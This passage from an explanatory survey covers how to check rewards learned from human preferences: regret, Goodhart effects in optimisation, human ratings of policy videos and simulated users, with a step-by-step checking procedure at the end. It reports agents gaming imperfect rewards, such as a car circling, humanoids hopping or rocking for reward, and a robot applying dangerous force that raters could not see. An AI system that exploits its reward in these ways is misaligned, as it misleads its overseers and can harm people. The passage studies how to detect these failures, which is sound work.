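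Their result assumes that some set of weights describes the person perfectly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if none does, even unlimited comparisons and training may not lead to the best policy, because the reward that best fits the old behaviour is generally not the one that best fits the behaviour training produces. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore judges a reward network by the true reward earned by the policy trained on it. This amounts to weighting prediction errors by an exponential factor that is largest where the optimised policy is most likely to go.

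### What a single regret score can hide

Regret measures the policy itself, so it detects the feeding robot's failure immediately. But a bad score may come from either the reward or the training algorithm, and regret doesn't distinguish between them. It also measures the policy only as it was when the designer stopped training.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how true return changes as an agent optimises an imperfect reward harder. They used small grids, random environments and tree-shaped ones, and varied the strength of a penalty that kept the policy random. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true return rose and then fell. The reward functions were random mixtures, so this figure doesn't estimate how often rewards learned from people behave this way.

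Their geometric explanation represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. At first the agent can move almost directly towards higher learned reward, and the learned and true returns usually both rise if the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the agent reaches a face, it can only move along it, and doing so to raise the learned reward may lower the true return. If the angle between the two rewards passes a critical value, the agent ends up at a different corner, which is the same kind of jump as the car's switch from driving to circling.

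A designer who checks one early version of a policy could therefore approve a reward that causes trouble later. Reusing the reward to train a new agent carries a similar risk, as the HalfCheetah experiments showed.

### What people can judge from video

People's ratings of policies come closest to the designer's intent, since nobody has to write the intent down as a reward function first. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested how well such ratings work. It introduces BIRD, a benchmark for systems such as Eureka that use a language model to write the reward. None of its rewards came from human comparisons, but judging the resulting policies is the same problem.

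Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies for completion (whether the policy did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected). Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 on completion but only 0.54 on naturalness. The correlations are based on only 24 and 17 clips that both rated, and two colleagues probably agree more than two strangers would.

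Completion ratings correlated well with the benchmarks' own scores for simple manipulation (0.78), but much less for assistive robots (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). With the assistive robots, raters often gave credit for a plausible pose because they couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient. One robot that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

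The reference reward supplied with the humanoid benchmark, HumanoidBench, scored some behaviors too highly. Nine of 67 policies for walking and crawling earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple programs that earned a comparable reward by hopping backwards and rocking in place, so a designer who looked only at the reward would have approved these programs as well as the nine policies.

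People watching video can reliably spot a strange gait, but not a dangerous amount of force. The comparisons used to learn the reward have the same limit, because people can't teach the algorithm how much force matters if they can't see it in the recordings.

Replacing people with an AI model made the ratings less reliable for the best policies. On high-scoring clips, the model's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. The study also used EPIC to measure how close each generated reward was to the reference reward. Closeness had almost no correlation with the trained policy's score (between −0.08 and 0.08). The researchers measured closeness on a competent policy's behaviour, which may not show how well a reward guides a policy early in training.

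### Simulated users as evidence of intent

Simulated users make regret measurable, can answer thousands of queries, and provide good evidence about whether an algorithm works when its assumptions hold. Knox and colleagues generated answers from the total-reward model and the regret model, then learned from each set using the model that produced it. The regret model did consistently better. This result shows which model is more useful when it is true, but they needed human data to test which one describes people.

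Lee and colleagues made simulated users more realistic in B-Pref by adding random mistakes and giving more weight to the end of a clip. But a simulated user's preferences still come only from the reward its programmer wrote. If that reward uses the same sub-rewards as the learning algorithm, the experiment can't reveal that one is missing. In an experiment by Tien and colleagues, feeding success fell from 97% to 4% when the simulated user's preferences depended on spilled food but the learned reward had no information about the food.

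Tests with simulated answers can overstate or understate how well a method works with human ones. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that some methods did better with simulated answers than with human ones on easy tasks. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one method did much worse with simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues found that human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on one task where human answers were more useful. For that task, the researchers had asked people to prefer a four-legged robot that stood upright, which happened to help it learn to move.

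Simulated users are best for finding faults in an algorithm and for comparing selection rules on regret. Studies that assign preferences to participants, such as those by Tung and colleagues and by Merker and colleagues, also include human error. To show whether a reward captures what people want, however, participants must judge by their own standards rather than assigned ones.

### A checking procedure

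If time allows only one check, the designer should watch the trained policy, because a good prediction score can coexist with a useless one. The full procedure for a weighted sum is:

1. Rehearse with simulated users. Give one user a reward built from the listed sub-rewards, and a second user a reward with an extra sub-reward that the algorithm can't see. If the first rehearsal produces a bad policy, fix the method before asking a person anything. The second shows what a missing sub-reward looks like in the results.
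2. Write down pairs with an obvious order before collecting answers. For a car, include Knox and colleagues' test of staying parked against driving well and then crashing. Add at least one bad behaviour that might earn a high reward, such as circling. The learned reward should rank every pair correctly.
3. Hold out the answers to about 40 randomly drawn queries, and repeat ten of them later to see how consistent the person is. Agreement on 36 of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 77% to 96%, so small differences mean little. Look at each wrong prediction, since several of the same kind suggest a missing sub-reward.
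4. Draw five weight vectors from the posterior and train three agents on each. If agents trained on the same vector behave differently, the training is unstable. If the behaviour differs mainly between vectors, the answers haven't settled what matters, and those trajectories make good new queries.
5. When a policy is bad, compare its learned return with that of a good trajectory, such as a demonstration. With weights of 1.2, 0.8 and 1, circling earns 10.8 and driving earns 10.2, so the reward is wrong. If the good trajectory earns more, the training is at fault.
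6. Show recordings to at least two people, including one who didn't design the reward. Use several saved versions of the policy and environments that played no part in the learning, and hide which policy made each recording. Ask separately whether the policy did the task and whether it did it acceptably. Display anything the video can't show, such as force or exact speed.
7. Count rare failures automatically. After 30 trips without a collision, the true rate could still be almost one in ten. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trips without a collision.
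8. Correct the cause and repeat the checks with new test pairs. Once the designer has used a wrong prediction to revise the reward, that pair no longer tests it.
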